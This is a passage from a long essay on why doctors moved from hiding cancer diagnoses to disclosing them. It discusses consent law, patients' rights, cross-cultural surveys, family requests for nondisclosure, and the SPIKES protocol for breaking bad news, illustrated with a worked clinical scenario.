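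The court refused to judge by medical custom what he should have been told. It doubted that doctors had a settled custom, and warned that the lack of one might be mistaken for a custom of keeping quiet. A doctor had to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider important when deciding about the treatment. The doctor also had to explain the alternatives and what was likely to happen without treatment, which for a cancer patient is a large part of the prognosis.

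By then, the court observed, lawsuits over disclosure had multiplied rapidly for a decade, so the timing fits a legal explanation. It is less clear how much the law forced doctors to do. Jay Katz described the doctrine as judges' "groping efforts" (Katz and Holder, *Informed Consent*), and in 1972 most American courts still measured disclosure by what doctors customarily did. That rule can hardly have pushed doctors away from their own custom, though fear of being sued may have affected them more than the rules did.

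Consent law also applies to a dying patient only when there is a decision to make about treatment. Under *Canterbury*, a patient could recover damages only if an undisclosed risk had harmed him and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. A man who was told that his pancreatic cancer was an inflammation, and went home without treatment, would have struggled to bring such a case. The court did recognise a broader duty to alert patients to an abnormality, or to tell them that a treatment wasn't working, but its test for risks concerned the choice of treatment. A doctor who offered the same man chemotherapy would have had to explain what the drugs could and couldn't do. So better treatment and consent law may have worked together, since each new drug gave more dying patients a treatment to consent to.

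### Scandals and patients' rights

Consent had an older history in research. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried German doctors for experiments on prisoners and declared voluntary consent essential. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* links the *Salgo* decision to this history. Salgo had accused his doctors of unauthorised experimentation, but the appeal court found no evidence of an experiment, so the link is loose. A 1962 American law required doctors testing new drugs to get consent from the people who took them, except where the doctor judged that asking would be against the patient's interests. University hospitals were testing cancer drugs, among other drugs, so this rule may have reached doctors like Novack's respondents early.

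In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them, telling them only that they had "bad blood". Doctors who hid a cancer diagnosis usually believed they were sparing the patient, whereas these doctors were using the men for a study. But patients can't easily tell why a doctor is withholding information, and after 1972 doctors could less easily ask people to trust their decisions about what to withhold.

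The patients' rights movement concluded that information about an illness belongs to the person who has it, whether or not the disease is curable. Jameton cites Howard Waitzkin, who observed doctors talking with patients and saw withholding information as a habit of domination that kept treatment under professional control. Feminist writers such as Susan Sherwin wanted medical knowledge spread more evenly so that patients could run their own lives.

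The movement's best-known document came from the hospitals. The trustees of the American Hospital Association affirmed a bill of rights in 1972, and its delegates adopted it the next year. It gave patients a right to "complete current information" about their diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, in terms they could be expected to understand. The next sentence, as reproduced in Wallace Community College's *The Patient's Bill of Rights*, made a broad exception for cases where telling the patient was "not medically advisable". The information should then go to an appropriate person on his behalf. A doctor who told a patient's wife but not the patient could have complied with the bill as easily as with the code of 1847. The association deleted the exception in 1992, according to its *A Patient's Bill of Rights* (1973) as later revised.

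Ordinary people's wishes had changed less than their doctors' habits. Veatch and Tai (1980), in *Talking about Death*, reviewed thirty years of surveys and found that laypeople had consistently said they wanted to know. The rights movement probably turned this existing wish into a demand that doctors found awkward to refuse. Veatch and Tai considered two changes that might explain why doctors became more willing to tell, one in their beliefs about how disclosure affects patients and the other in the ethical norms they applied to it. The movement and the courts bear mainly on the norms, so a change in beliefs would need another explanation.

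### What the dying already knew

In *Awareness of Dying* (1965), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described how staff and dying patients in San Francisco Bay Area hospitals dealt with what each side knew about what the other knew. Sometimes the patient did not know he was dying. Often he suspected it and tried to trick the staff into confirming it. In other cases the patient and the staff both knew, and knew that the other knew, but talked about something else, which Glaser and Strauss called mutual pretence. If that was common, concealment was protecting fewer people than doctors supposed, and many patients knew they were dying but had to face it alone.

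Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist, interviewed dying cancer patients at length for *On Death and Dying* (1969). She reported that their first negative reactions normally gave way to a sequence of feelings that ended in acceptance, with some hope remaining. Doctors had feared that the truth would leave patients in permanent despair, but in her account the despair passed. She also gave doctors something to do after telling, because helping a patient through this sequence could count as treatment. The hospice movement adopted this view of dying.

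Her evidence was too weak to settle whether telling is safe. The patients had agreed to talk about dying, and interviews can't show how they would have felt if nobody had told them. Jameton also mentions Ernest Becker's objection that most people fear death too much to accept it. But her book could have changed doctors' minds even if it was wrong. The dates fit well, and so does the subject, because her argument, unlike better treatment or consent law, was about patients nobody could cure.

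### Too many people in on the secret

Jameton adds a practical cause, which is that a doctor in a large hospital who wanted to deceive a patient had to involve dozens of other people. Nurses spent more time with the patient than the doctor did, and some of them resented orders to keep quiet. The diagnosis was also in the patient's notes. In January 1972 The Spectator, a British magazine, followed a set of hospital records from the clerks to the nurses, the doctor and his secretary, and concluded that no administrative method could keep the information to the doctor alone. Its concern was confidentiality, but the same records could also reveal a cancer that a doctor was trying to hide from the patient. Hoerr's industrialist learned from an insurance form that he had stomach cancer.

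This applies to curable and incurable disease alike. It explains why concealment became harder, but not why doctors came to think it wrong. They could have responded by organising the deception better. Italy and Japan also had large modern hospitals, and many of their doctors kept cancer diagnoses from patients for years after American doctors had stopped.

### The diagnosis came out before the prognosis

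A 1982 Louis Harris poll for a presidential commission on bioethics helps to separate these causes, because it asked doctors about a patient who was almost certain to die. George Annas reports that only 13% of the doctors said they would give a patient with confirmed, advanced lung cancer a "straight statistical prognosis". Another 28% would say that they couldn't tell how long the patient might live, but would stress that most people in that condition live no longer than a year. More than half would have done neither, five years after nearly all of Novack's doctors had said they would disclose the diagnosis.

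So the reversal was mainly about naming the disease. One would expect roughly this from consent law, since a patient has to know he has cancer before he can agree to cancer treatment, but a doctor can often get his agreement without saying how many months he has. Kübler-Ross's influence would have a similar effect, because she wanted open conversation with the dying but strongly opposed giving them detailed predictions of how long they would live. The hospital association's bill fits the poll less well, because it promised patients the prognosis in the same sentence as the diagnosis.

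Japan changed in the same order. According to *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a study of Japanese public attitudes, doctors there gradually began to tell patients they had cancer in the early 1990s, as informed consent spread. They often still concealed the prognosis, especially when the disease was incurable. Consent and disclosure came together in two very different countries, which is some reason to think consent mattered in both, although other things were changing in Japan too.

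American doctors started telling patients for several reasons. Better treatment made the conversation easier and gave patients decisions to make, but the Italian study suggests that doctors can treat a cancer without telling the patient what it is. Consent law and the rights movement gave doctors a duty to tell. The writers on dying seem the most likely reason that this duty came to cover people for whom medicine could do little, and large hospitals made the old policy tiring to keep up. It is probably impossible to know how much each contributed. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, a 2021 paper on the decline of medical paternalism, says the causes of that decline are notoriously difficult to pin down and hard to separate from its effects. *Canterbury*, for example, may have pushed doctors towards telling, or the judges may have been responding to the same change of opinion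 as everyone else.

### The new rules

The profession's written rules came too late to have caused the change. In 1980 the AMA revised its principles to require that a doctor "deal honestly with patients and colleagues". Until then, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*, its code had contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients. The new principle did not mention disclosure, and the hospital association's bill, despite its exceptions, had already required more.

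Therapeutic privilege survived in a much narrower form. The court in *Canterbury* accepted that a few patients might become so ill or distraught on hearing of a risk that they couldn't decide rationally, and it let doctors withhold information from them. But it feared that a broad privilege "might devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor couldn't keep quiet merely because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thought necessary, which was the reason Canterbury's surgeon had given for keeping quiet. The doctor also had to produce evidence that telling the patient would have been dangerous, and the jury made the final decision. This partly answered Hooker's old complaint that doctors merely assume the truth will do harm.

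Under current American guidance, the privilege is mostly permission to wait. The AMA advises doctors who are thinking of delaying disclosure to consult the family, colleagues or an ethics committee about the harms and benefits of waiting. They should then monitor the patient and offer the full information once the patient is able to decide whether to receive it, following a definite plan so that the delay doesn't become permanent. Saint Joseph's University still allows withholding when there is compelling evidence of real and predictable harm, such as when the news would make a depressed patient actively suicidal. American doctors once commonly used the privilege to hide terminal cancer, but I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that this practice has almost disappeared since the 1970s.

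A 1995 Japanese ruling shows how much discretion the older version left doctors. A doctor had told a woman with gallbladder cancer that she had a gallstone and needed to come into hospital. She never came back, so neither she nor her family learned the truth from him. *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan* reports that the country's Supreme Court sided with the doctor, ruling that he could override her right to decide if he judged that the diagnosis might affect her badly. The court put avoiding harm first, but the lie may also have harmed her, since it gave her less reason to hurry back than the truth would have.

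Britain's courts continued to judge disclosure largely by what responsible doctors would say until *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a risk of about 9–10% that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court adopted a test close to *Canterbury*'s and added that a doctor must disclose a risk if she knows, or ought to know, that the particular patient would think it important. The court kept an exception for information that would seriously damage the patient's health, but doctors may not use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice they think is bad for her.

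## What did patients want to know, and does it vary by country?

Under *Montgomery*, a British doctor has to consider what her particular patient would want to know. A few doctors asked patients about this long before a court required it, even in the years of concealment.

In 1950 William Kelly and Stanley Friesen, of the Minnesota and Kansas medical schools, published a survey of 200 people, half of whom had cancer. Time reported that 89 of the 100 cancer patients preferred to know they had it. Since 85 of the 100 already knew, some may have come to approve of knowing. But at least four of the 89 must have been among the 15 who said they hadn't known.

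Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in the small town of Bremen, Indiana, asked 477 of his patients what they would want if they got cancer. According to Time, 96.5% would want to know, and 88.5% would want their close relatives to know too.

The general public seemed less keen on disclosure. In a 1948 survey for the American Cancer Society, interviewers asked 1,244 adults whether a person should be told when a doctor finds that they have cancer. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) reports that 63% gave a clear yes. Repeat surveys found 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962.

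The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. Bowen asked people about themselves, while the pollsters asked about "a person". Someone who is sure she could bear the news may doubt that her mother could. She may also think the answer depends on the person, which wouldn't count as a clear yes, but when the question is about herself, she knows the person. The samples also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Like the people in the national poll, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient is judging what somebody else can bear.

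### Patients who denied that anyone had told them

Bowen's patients were mostly answering about an illness they imagined having, but in Manchester two doctors studied about 230 people whose consultant had told them directly that they had cancer. The Spectator's *Telling the Patient*, a 1959 account of the study, says that by far the largest group approved. About 7% disapproved, all of them women. About a fifth, somewhat more of them men than women, denied that the consultant had told them anything. "He didn't say what it was," one said. "They don't tell you anything."

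The magazine's medical columnist said this happened because the mind shuts out a threat, not because patients misunderstood, but misunderstanding would be hard to rule out in every case. Either way, patients' reports of what their doctors said are less reliable than they look. If the women in the Italian breast cancer study denied being told at the same rate as the Manchester patients, doctors had told about 59% of them rather than 47%, which is still far from all.

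The Manchester patients had early cancers, and the consultants had selected them. Most of those who approved added that doctors should tell only people whose growth is curable. Their approval is therefore weak evidence about patients like the man with pancreatic cancer, for whom the prognosis is also bad news.

### Four groups in Los Angeles

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over about a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. They interviewed 200 people from each of four ethnic groups at senior centres in Los Angeles County.

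| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient it is cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the main decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

In every group, fewer people favoured telling the patient the prognosis than the diagnosis. At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family both. So the Korean and Mexican Americans who opposed telling the patient mostly wanted the doctor to tell the relatives instead.

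Ethnicity predicted the answers better than anything else the researchers measured, but there were large differences within groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured disclosing the diagnosis, against 60% of the rest. Almost half of the Korean Americans favoured it. A doctor who assumed that an elderly Korean American would rather not know could easily be wrong, especially as the question was again about "the patient" rather than the respondent. Blackhall and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions or would prefer their families to.

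### Japan since the 1990s

As Japanese doctors began to tell patients they had cancer, the share of people who said they would want to know rose from 59% in 1989 to 76% in 2000 in the Asahi newspaper's polls, and from 70% in 1994 to 78% in 2001 in the Yomiuri's. In the United States, people wanted to know well before doctors began telling them, but in Japan both changes happened over roughly the same years, so each may have encouraged the other.

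*Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* reports a 2002 Tokyo survey that asked 246 voters in their forties and fifties to imagine that a doctor had found they had terminal cancer. About 85% wanted to hear everything about the diagnosis, and only 3% wanted to hear nothing. Asked about their expected length of survival, 32% wanted a full answer at once, 11% wanted one later, half wanted only a general idea, and 6% wanted nothing. A yes-or-no question would have made that half choose between a full answer and none, which may be one reason support for disclosing a prognosis looks so low in other surveys.

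The researchers also asked who could overrule these wishes. Of the people who had not asked to hear everything at once, about 70% would accept a doctor's decision to tell them everything anyway. Of those who wanted information, only about a quarter would accept a doctor's decision to withhold it, and about a third would accept their family's. More than half wanted to hear the news before their relatives, and about one in ten wanted to hear it after them. These answers suggest that people in Tokyo minded having information withheld against their wishes more than being given information they did not want, though the figures are over twenty years old and come from people too young to represent most cancer patients.

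### Saudi Arabia

Saudi surveys show the same gap between what people want to know themselves and what they think others should be told. Aljubran describes a small survey at a teaching hospital in the Eastern Province in which 113 of 114 cancer patients wanted all the information about their cancer and the other wanted some of it. Yet in a 2008 study of 264 people attending hospitals around the country, only 51% would tell a patient with incurable cancer rather than the family, and 49% would tell the patient if the family objected.

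A newer study suggests that public opinion may have changed. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed people in Jeddah between 2019 and 2021, including shoppers in four malls. About 91% of the public thought a patient should learn that she has cancer, against 84% of the group described as patients. That group evidently included relatives, since the cancers were gynaecological and 74 of its 203 members were men. The difference therefore doesn't show that patients want to know less than the public thinks they should.

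Only 36% of that group, 25% of the public and 7% of the doctors favoured telling a patient about "any possible poor or unfavorable prognosis". But 94% of the doctors would tell a patient that her treatment had failed, and about nine in ten people in every group favoured telling her about every significant change in her condition or expected outcome. Perhaps respondents thought the first question was about listing everything that might go wrong, not about whether to conceal a bad prognosis. The exact figures for prognosis probably depend heavily on how the researchers worded the question.

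### What relatives prefer

In several countries, the main disagreement is between patients and their relatives. *Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran* (Karimi Rozveh, Nabi Amjad and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. In the largest, a national survey of 1,226 patients, most wanted to know their diagnosis or prognosis, but only 47% had been told their diagnosis. In another, 88% of 150 patients said doctors should tell the truth in the early stages of cancer, and 78% said they should in the terminal stage. In a third, most of the 155 relatives opposed telling patients the truth because they thought patients were too frail to hear it.

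Doctors often side with the relatives. For *Cancer physicians’ attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient* (2013), Pang, Ho and Lee gave questionnaires to 150 cancer doctors in Singapore, and 57 replied. Of these, 61% would disclose the diagnosis directly to a younger patient, but only 9% to an older one. For older patients, 54% would go to the family first, and 84% named the family's wishes among their main reasons for not disclosing. None would tell only the family.

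The same doctors treated the two patients differently, so a general Singaporean attitude to truth can't explain the difference. Dependence on family may explain more of it. Most older Singaporeans live with a spouse or children, and 63% rely on their children as their main source of income. A doctor can't easily ignore relatives who pay for the treatment and provide the care.

In a 1992 letter reproduced in *Truth Telling to the Patient* (Lagay, 1999), the oncologist Antonella Surbone recalled learning as a student in the 1970s that the Italian medical association's code let doctors hide a fatal prognosis from the patient but not from the family. A 1989 revision required doctors to answer patients' questions clearly, but still let them withhold or soften a fatal prognosis as long as they told the family. A 1986 television survey had found Italians about equally divided on telling patients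 the truth.

Patients' wishes and medical practice can also differ in countries where disclosure is normal. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* cites a study of 907 Swedish widowers. Most thought a husband should learn immediately that his wife's cancer is incurable, but 41% had learned it only in the last week of her life or not at all.

### China in 2025 and 2026

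The disagreement is especially clear in China. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which about 90% of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis and half of the relatives had chosen to conceal it. The margin of error for the second figure runs from about 33% to 67%. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% supported telling patients directly, yet 72.1% left the decision to the family. Many patients therefore remain uninformed even though both they and the staff favour disclosure.

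Hu and her colleagues interviewed 41 relatives in Jiangsu province about what they had told a family member with cancer. Many had called the cancer "a lump" or an inflammation, and some had asked the doctor to use the same word. Few had a fixed plan, and most told the patient more when treatment was going well or when the patient became suspicious. One woman waited until her mother's symptoms were under control, then asked whether she could accept it if life might not be long. The mother joked that the earth would be unlivable otherwise, and her daughter told her the diagnosis step by step. Others found that their approach failed when the cancer came back, because they had to explain the new treatment. One man had never told his wife that she had cancer, and when she relapsed he was terrified that the shock of finding out would make her decline faster.

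*The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) helps explain why people conceal from others what they would want to hear themselves. In 2018 Li interviewed 13 patients, 14 family carers and 9 medical professionals in Tianjin and Beijing. Thinking as carers, most said that patients did better when the family controlled the information, but when Li asked what they would want as patients, most said the truth.

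They saw no contradiction in this, because they believed that people differ in "psychological resilience" and that they had enough of it themselves. Any one of them could be right, but most people can't be both strong enough to hear the truth and too weak for it. The sample is small and every patient in it already knew the diagnosis, but the same belief would explain the gap between Bowen's patients and the American public.

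### When a family asks the doctor not to tell

*Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure* (Cochella and Pedersen, 2003) describes a 70-year-old Greek woman in the United States who knows she has pancreatic cancer. A surgeon has since found that it has spread to her liver, but has not told her because her family asked him not to. She asks her new doctor, through a relative who is interpreting, "Should we try chemotherapy?" The family asks the new doctor not to tell her about the spread either. They say that she would give up hope and that doctors in Greece withhold such news.

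In 2007, two American doctors, James Hallenbeck and Robert Arnold, published a method for this situation, based on Hallenbeck's earlier steps. *Responding to Requests for Non-disclosure* (Chaitin and Rosielle, 2009) adapts it for everyday use. The doctor first stays calm and asks the family to say more. He doesn't say that he has to tell the patient, because this would lose the family's trust and would be inaccurate, since she may not want to know. He asks what they fear will happen, how she has taken bad news before, and whether she has ever said what she would want. They may object only to something narrower than disclosure, such as the word "dying", an estimate in months, or her hearing the news alone.

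He then asks what she already knows. Her skin is yellow, she is tired, and she knows she has had an operation for cancer. She may well have guessed that it has spread, and may be keeping quiet to protect her children. The doctor acknowledges how frightened the family is before giving his own view. He tells them that he wants what is best for her, which includes letting her make decisions in the way she prefers. He can also point out, in case they haven't considered it, that she has asked about chemotherapy and he can't advise her honestly without saying what it could achieve.

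Finally he proposes a compromise. With the family in the room, he will tell her a little and then ask how much more she wants to hear. Chaitin and Rosielle suggest saying that some people want to know everything about their condition, while others prefer the doctors to talk with their family, and asking which she would prefer. Before he goes in, he tells the relatives what he will say, and they all agree to accept her answer. He tells her if she wants to know, but if she says, "Talk to my son," he talks to her son instead and respects her choice not to hear about her liver. Aljubran, who recommends this method for Saudi Arabia, would also warn the family that the doctor must tell the patient the truth if she asks for it.

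The Greek case shows some weak points in the method. If the patient's son translates the question, the doctor can't be sure what she has heard, so Cochella and Pedersen advise using a professional interpreter, preferably one unrelated to her. She may also give the answer her children want if they are watching, so the doctor might do well to ask again when they have gone home. The question itself may alarm her. Chaitin and Rosielle recommend asking it before the test results arrive, when it sounds routine, but her surgeon has missed that chance. Hu and colleagues also note that strategies of this kind still lack strong empirical support. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to guess what the patient wants.

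### Should the family decide?

Defenders of family decision-making would say that this method still assumes an American idea of the patient as an individual with private wishes. Li and her co-authors describe a Chinese version of the argument, in which an illness happens to a family, and the family decides together what is best for its sick member. This expresses filial piety, the Confucian duty to care for one's parents. Surbone reported a similar feeling in Italy, where people often took *autonomia* to mean isolation. To them, giving a frightened person a lot of facts and a decision to make looked like leaving her to suffer alone.

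Families also believe concealment works. They fear that a patient who knows the truth will stop eating, refuse treatment to spare the family the expense, or kill herself. One man in Li's study told of an uncle with suspected stomach cancer who had eaten nothing for days. When the uncle heard he only had gastritis, he immediately said he was hungry. Like Holmes's stories, this one is weak evidence, particularly because the uncle turned out not to have cancer.

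A third argument is that some patients want their relatives to take over. CancerNetwork describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer, whose family explained that in their community the doctor should give any information to her husband. The article uses the term "voluntary diminished autonomy" in discussing such cases. If she has freely handed the decisions to her husband, a doctor who insisted on telling her everything would override her choice in the name of respecting her autonomy. This seems right, but it is a reason to find out what she wants, since her family's account of their customs isn't enough to establish that.

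The surveys give some reason to doubt such accounts. In Iran and China, relatives have often opposed disclosures that most patients wanted. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* cites a Taiwanese study of terminally ill patients whose answers did not support the claim that patients from their culture have different preferences about being told. Hu and her colleagues also point out that Confucian ethics values righteousness and trustworthiness as well as the harmony that families appeal to when they conceal a diagnosis.

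Concealment can also do direct harm. One of the women Li interviewed had acute leukaemia. Her husband told her that she had "some problems" and that infusions would cure her, so whenever her doctor recommended a bone marrow transplant, she refused it as unnecessary. She found out the truth at the end of her fifth course of treatment, more than a year after the diagnosis, and then accepted the transplant.

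Silence may also isolate patients. Surbone described a divorced woman in Italy who was dying of breast cancer and whose doctors had told her she had arthritis. She tried in secret to arrange for the future of her four children, and failed. Surbone thought such patients knew or strongly suspected the truth. Saldivia-Siracusa, Dos Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis*, reviewed 16 studies and found that about 13% of the patients had learned their diagnosis by overhearing conversations, reading their records or noticing a change in their relatives, rather than from a doctor or carer.

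A decision may also reflect who has power in the family. In one of the Jiangsu families, the eldest uncle refused to let anyone tell the grandmother, the uncle who paid for most of her treatment agreed, and the others went along. They may have judged her wishes correctly, but nobody in this account seems to have asked her.

A defender of concealment could fairly reply that interviews are biased against it. Researchers can talk to patients who discovered the secret and resented it, but not to those who died without suspecting. Nobody knows how many such patients there were, or whether they would have been grateful. But a doctor can usually find out what a living patient wants by asking her, and she can still leave the decisions to her family.

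### The right not to know in law

The right not to know in Article 10 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention protects the patient's wishes rather than the family's, because the text mentions only "the wishes of individuals". Relatives' belief that their mother wouldn't want to know is evidence of her wishes, but this wording gives them no right of their own to keep the information from her. A doctor who has never asked her what she wants to know can't claim to be following her wishes either.

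The Council of Europe's text allows restrictions on both the right to know and the right not to know in exceptional cases, if they are set by law and serve the patient's interests. Such restrictions could allow a doctor to withhold information under a narrow therapeutic privilege, or to tell a patient something she had asked not to hear if her health depended on it. Cochella and Pedersen write that US law and the way courts apply it suggest that a doctor is not liable for withholding bad news from a patient who has clearly said she doesn't want it. They advise doctors to record the conversation in the patient's notes.

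The people this right protects are a minority in most surveys, but not always a tiny one. *What Is a Good Death in South Asia* reports that nearly a quarter of the dialysis patients in one Pakistani study did not think it very important to know their prognosis. Someone who refuses the information may also still be willing to hear part of it. One of the few people in Li's study who wanted her family to handle the information said that doctors announcing a terminal diagnosis were like judges passing a death sentence. She said she would accept hearing some of it from her family, as long as it came "slowly, very slowly".

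## How do the protocols for breaking bad news work?

Asking a patient how much she wants to hear is only one part of breaking bad news, and few doctors used to learn how to do the rest. When Baile and colleagues surveyed cancer specialists in 1998, about three-quarters said they broke bad news at least five times a month. But 42% had no training in it and had never sat in while another doctor did it, and only 26% had a consistent plan.

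SPIKES is a protocol for breaking bad news in six steps: setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotions, and strategy and summary. Baile and his co-authors compared it to resuscitation, where each step depends on the one before. By the end, the doctor should have learned what the patient understands and is ready to hear, given him the information he wants, supported him and made a plan with him. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, report that the SPIKES paper is still the most frequently accessed article in its journal, *The Oncologist*.

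A plan also helps with the doctor's own reluctance. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and others found that people who have to deliver bad news feel anxious and responsible for it, and fear that the listener will think badly of them. So they put it off, especially if the listener already seems upset. Tesser called this the MUM effect. The doctor whose patient expects gallstones probably feels some of this reluctance.

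### Setting

Before going in, the clinician rehearses what she will say and how she will respond if the patient cries or asks a hard question. She finds a private room, or at least draws the curtains round the bed. She puts tissues within reach, silences her pager and sits down. If she has just examined him, she lets him dress before they talk. He decides who else should be there.

These preparations are meant to let doctor and patient talk without distraction, but the patient may ask before they are finished. This man asks "Is it serious?" while the doctor is still standing. She tells him there is something on the scan they need to talk through properly, and asks whether his wife is with him. He says his wife is parking the car and he would like to wait for her. Ten minutes later the doctor takes them both to a quiet room and says she has half an hour and nobody will interrupt.

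He has spent those ten minutes knowing that something is wrong. The wait seems worth it to have his wife beside him, and he chose it, but a doctor who dreads the conversation could use the same step as an excuse to put it off until tomorrow. Some workplaces also make the step nearly impossible. *Breaking Bad News*, a review for cancer nurses by Bumb, Keefe and colleagues, mentions emergency departments without privacy and overbooked clinics without time.

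The evidence for finer points of the protocols, such as sitting down, is mixed. *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News* (Berkey, Wiedemer and Vithalani, 2018) reports that patients think a doctor who sits has stayed longer, and that in one study women with cancer found a seated doctor more compassionate. Another study found that sitting made no difference to how patients rated the doctor's bedside manner. Berkey and his co-authors suggest asking patients what they would like.

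### Perception

Baile and colleagues sum up the next two steps as "before you tell, ask". The doctor asks an open question about what the patient thinks is going on, so that she can correct his misunderstandings and start from what he already believes.

The doctor asks the man what he thinks is causing the pain. "Gallstones," he says. "My sister had them. She was home in two days." His wife says that he has lost a lot of weight and she doesn't think gallstones do that. The doctor now knows that the man is far from expecting bad news and that his wife has begun to suspect something more serious than gallstones.

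This step can also show that a patient hopes for something medicine can't do. Baile and colleagues give the example of a patient who says he has heard the doctor works miracles. They advise asking him to tell the story of his illness, because the fears behind the hope usually come out. A patient may want a cure partly because he has lost his job or can't look after his family, and the doctor may be able to help with some of these problems.

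The question can go wrong if the doctor asks it as a formality and then gives her prepared speech anyway. It can also sound like a quiz. The man can see that she has his scan, so if she asks three or four questions about what he understands, he may reasonably wonder why she doesn't just tell him.

### Invitation

The doctor then asks whether he wants to know all the details or just the main points. "Just tell me what it is," he says.

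Berkey and colleagues also suggest asking, "Would it be okay if I give you those test results now?" This is polite and gives the patient some control over the timing, but few people will say no to a doctor holding their results. A question gives the patient a real choice when he can comfortably give either answer.

If the patient had said he didn't want details, the doctor would have offered to answer questions later or to talk to a relative. Berkey and colleagues also advise asking why, since a patient who declines may only be waiting for his wife to arrive. Baile and colleagues, like Chaitin and Rosielle, suggest asking earlier how much the patient wants to know, when the doctor orders the tests.

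The most common mistake is probably to treat one answer as covering everything. A patient who says "Just tell me what it is" has asked for the diagnosis but not the prognosis. Patients may also become more likely to avoid information as their illness gets worse, according to Baile and colleagues. So the doctor has to repeat this step before each new piece of news.

### Knowledge

The doctor starts with a warning. "I'm afraid it isn't gallstones," she says. "It's more serious than that." She waits until the patient looks up, tells him, "The scan shows a cancer in your pancreas, and it has spread to your liver," and then stops talking.

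The warning gives the patient a few seconds to prepare, which may lessen the shock and help him take in the news. But Berkey and colleagues note that some patients would rather not be warned. A warning that runs on for several sentences would be cruel, because the patient would spend them guessing what the news is.

The rest of the advice is about making the facts easy to take in. The doctor uses the patient's own vocabulary, so she says "spread" rather than "metastasised". She gives the information in small pieces and checks that he has understood each one. BREAKS, a similar protocol from India, sets a limit of three pieces at a time. The doctor also avoids brutal phrasing, and she never says there is nothing more she can do, because she can still treat his pain.

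At this step, some doctors blur the news, as the doctors in Oken's survey did when they said "lesion", while others deliver it quickly and leave. Bosshard, Guttormsen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving breaking bad news communication skills through stress arousal reappraisal*, attribute both failures partly to doctors' own stress, which can lead them to play down the diagnosis, offer misplaced optimism or make a "hit-and-run" disclosure. A nervous doctor may also keep talking to fill an uncomfortable silence, explaining drugs and side effects to a patient who stopped listening at the word "cancer".

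This doctor has still not told him that the cancer is incurable. She can wait a few minutes to say it, but she can't leave it out, because without it he would misunderstand everything she says about treatment.

### Emotions

More than half of the specialists in the 1998 poll expected responding to the patient's emotions to be the hardest step. Baile and colleagues divide it into four parts. The doctor notices an emotion, names it to herself, works out what caused it, and says something that shows she has connected the emotion to its cause. If she can't tell what the patient is feeling, she asks.

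The man stares at the floor, and his wife begins to cry. The doctor moves the tissues closer and says nothing for a while. Then she says, "You came in expecting gallstones. This must be a terrible shock." He says he was going to stay with his daughter in the spring, because she is having a baby.

She asks him to tell her about the baby, his first grandchild, who is due in April. She doesn't say "I'm sure you'll still go", because she isn't sure, and he would remember it in the spring. "I can see how much you want to be there," she says. After a minute he asks whether a surgeon can cut the cancer out. "I wish we could," she says. "It has spread too far for an operation to get rid of it, and we don't have a treatment that can cure it."

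"I wish" is useful because it puts her on his side without suggesting that what he wants is possible. Berkey and colleagues similarly say that a doctor can accept a patient's desire for a cure without agreeing that a cure is likely.

This step has a partly practical purpose, because people who are overwhelmed don't absorb information. Baile and colleagues therefore advise continuing with empathic replies until the patient is calmer. Reassuring him too soon defeats this purpose, since he will take it to mean that the doctor wants him to stop crying. The doctor may also name the wrong emotion. If she tells a frightened man that he seems angry, he has to correct her when he has other things to think about.

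### Strategy and summary

The doctor asks the patient whether he would like to discuss the next steps now or another day. He says now. She explains that chemotherapy may hold the cancer back for a time and that she can start treating the pain today. Then she asks what he will tell his daughter when he rings her tonight.

"That it's cancer," he says, "and you're going to treat it."

This is accurate, but he could mean two things by "treat". She says, "Yes, we can treat it, to give you more time and keep you comfortable. The treatment won't make it go away." He nods and says he understood that, but hadn't worked out how to say it to her. She offers to see them both again on Thursday and gives them a number to ring before then. She also tells him he can ask her if he ever wants to talk about how much time he might have, but he doesn't ask today.

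A plan tends to make patients less anxious, and agreeing on it together lets the doctor find out what the patient cares about, which now includes a baby due in April. The summary also catches misunderstandings, which are common. Berkey and colleagues cite a study in which more than 60% of patients having radiation for incurable lung cancer thought it might cure them. A doctor who asks only "Do you have any questions?" won't discover a misunderstanding like this, because the patient doesn't know he has anything to ask.

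The treatment-planning step fails if the doctor rushes to it because she is more comfortable talking about treatment than the rest of the news. She can then fill the remaining time with appointments and drug names, leaving the patient with the impression that so much treatment must be aimed at a cure.

### What the alternatives change

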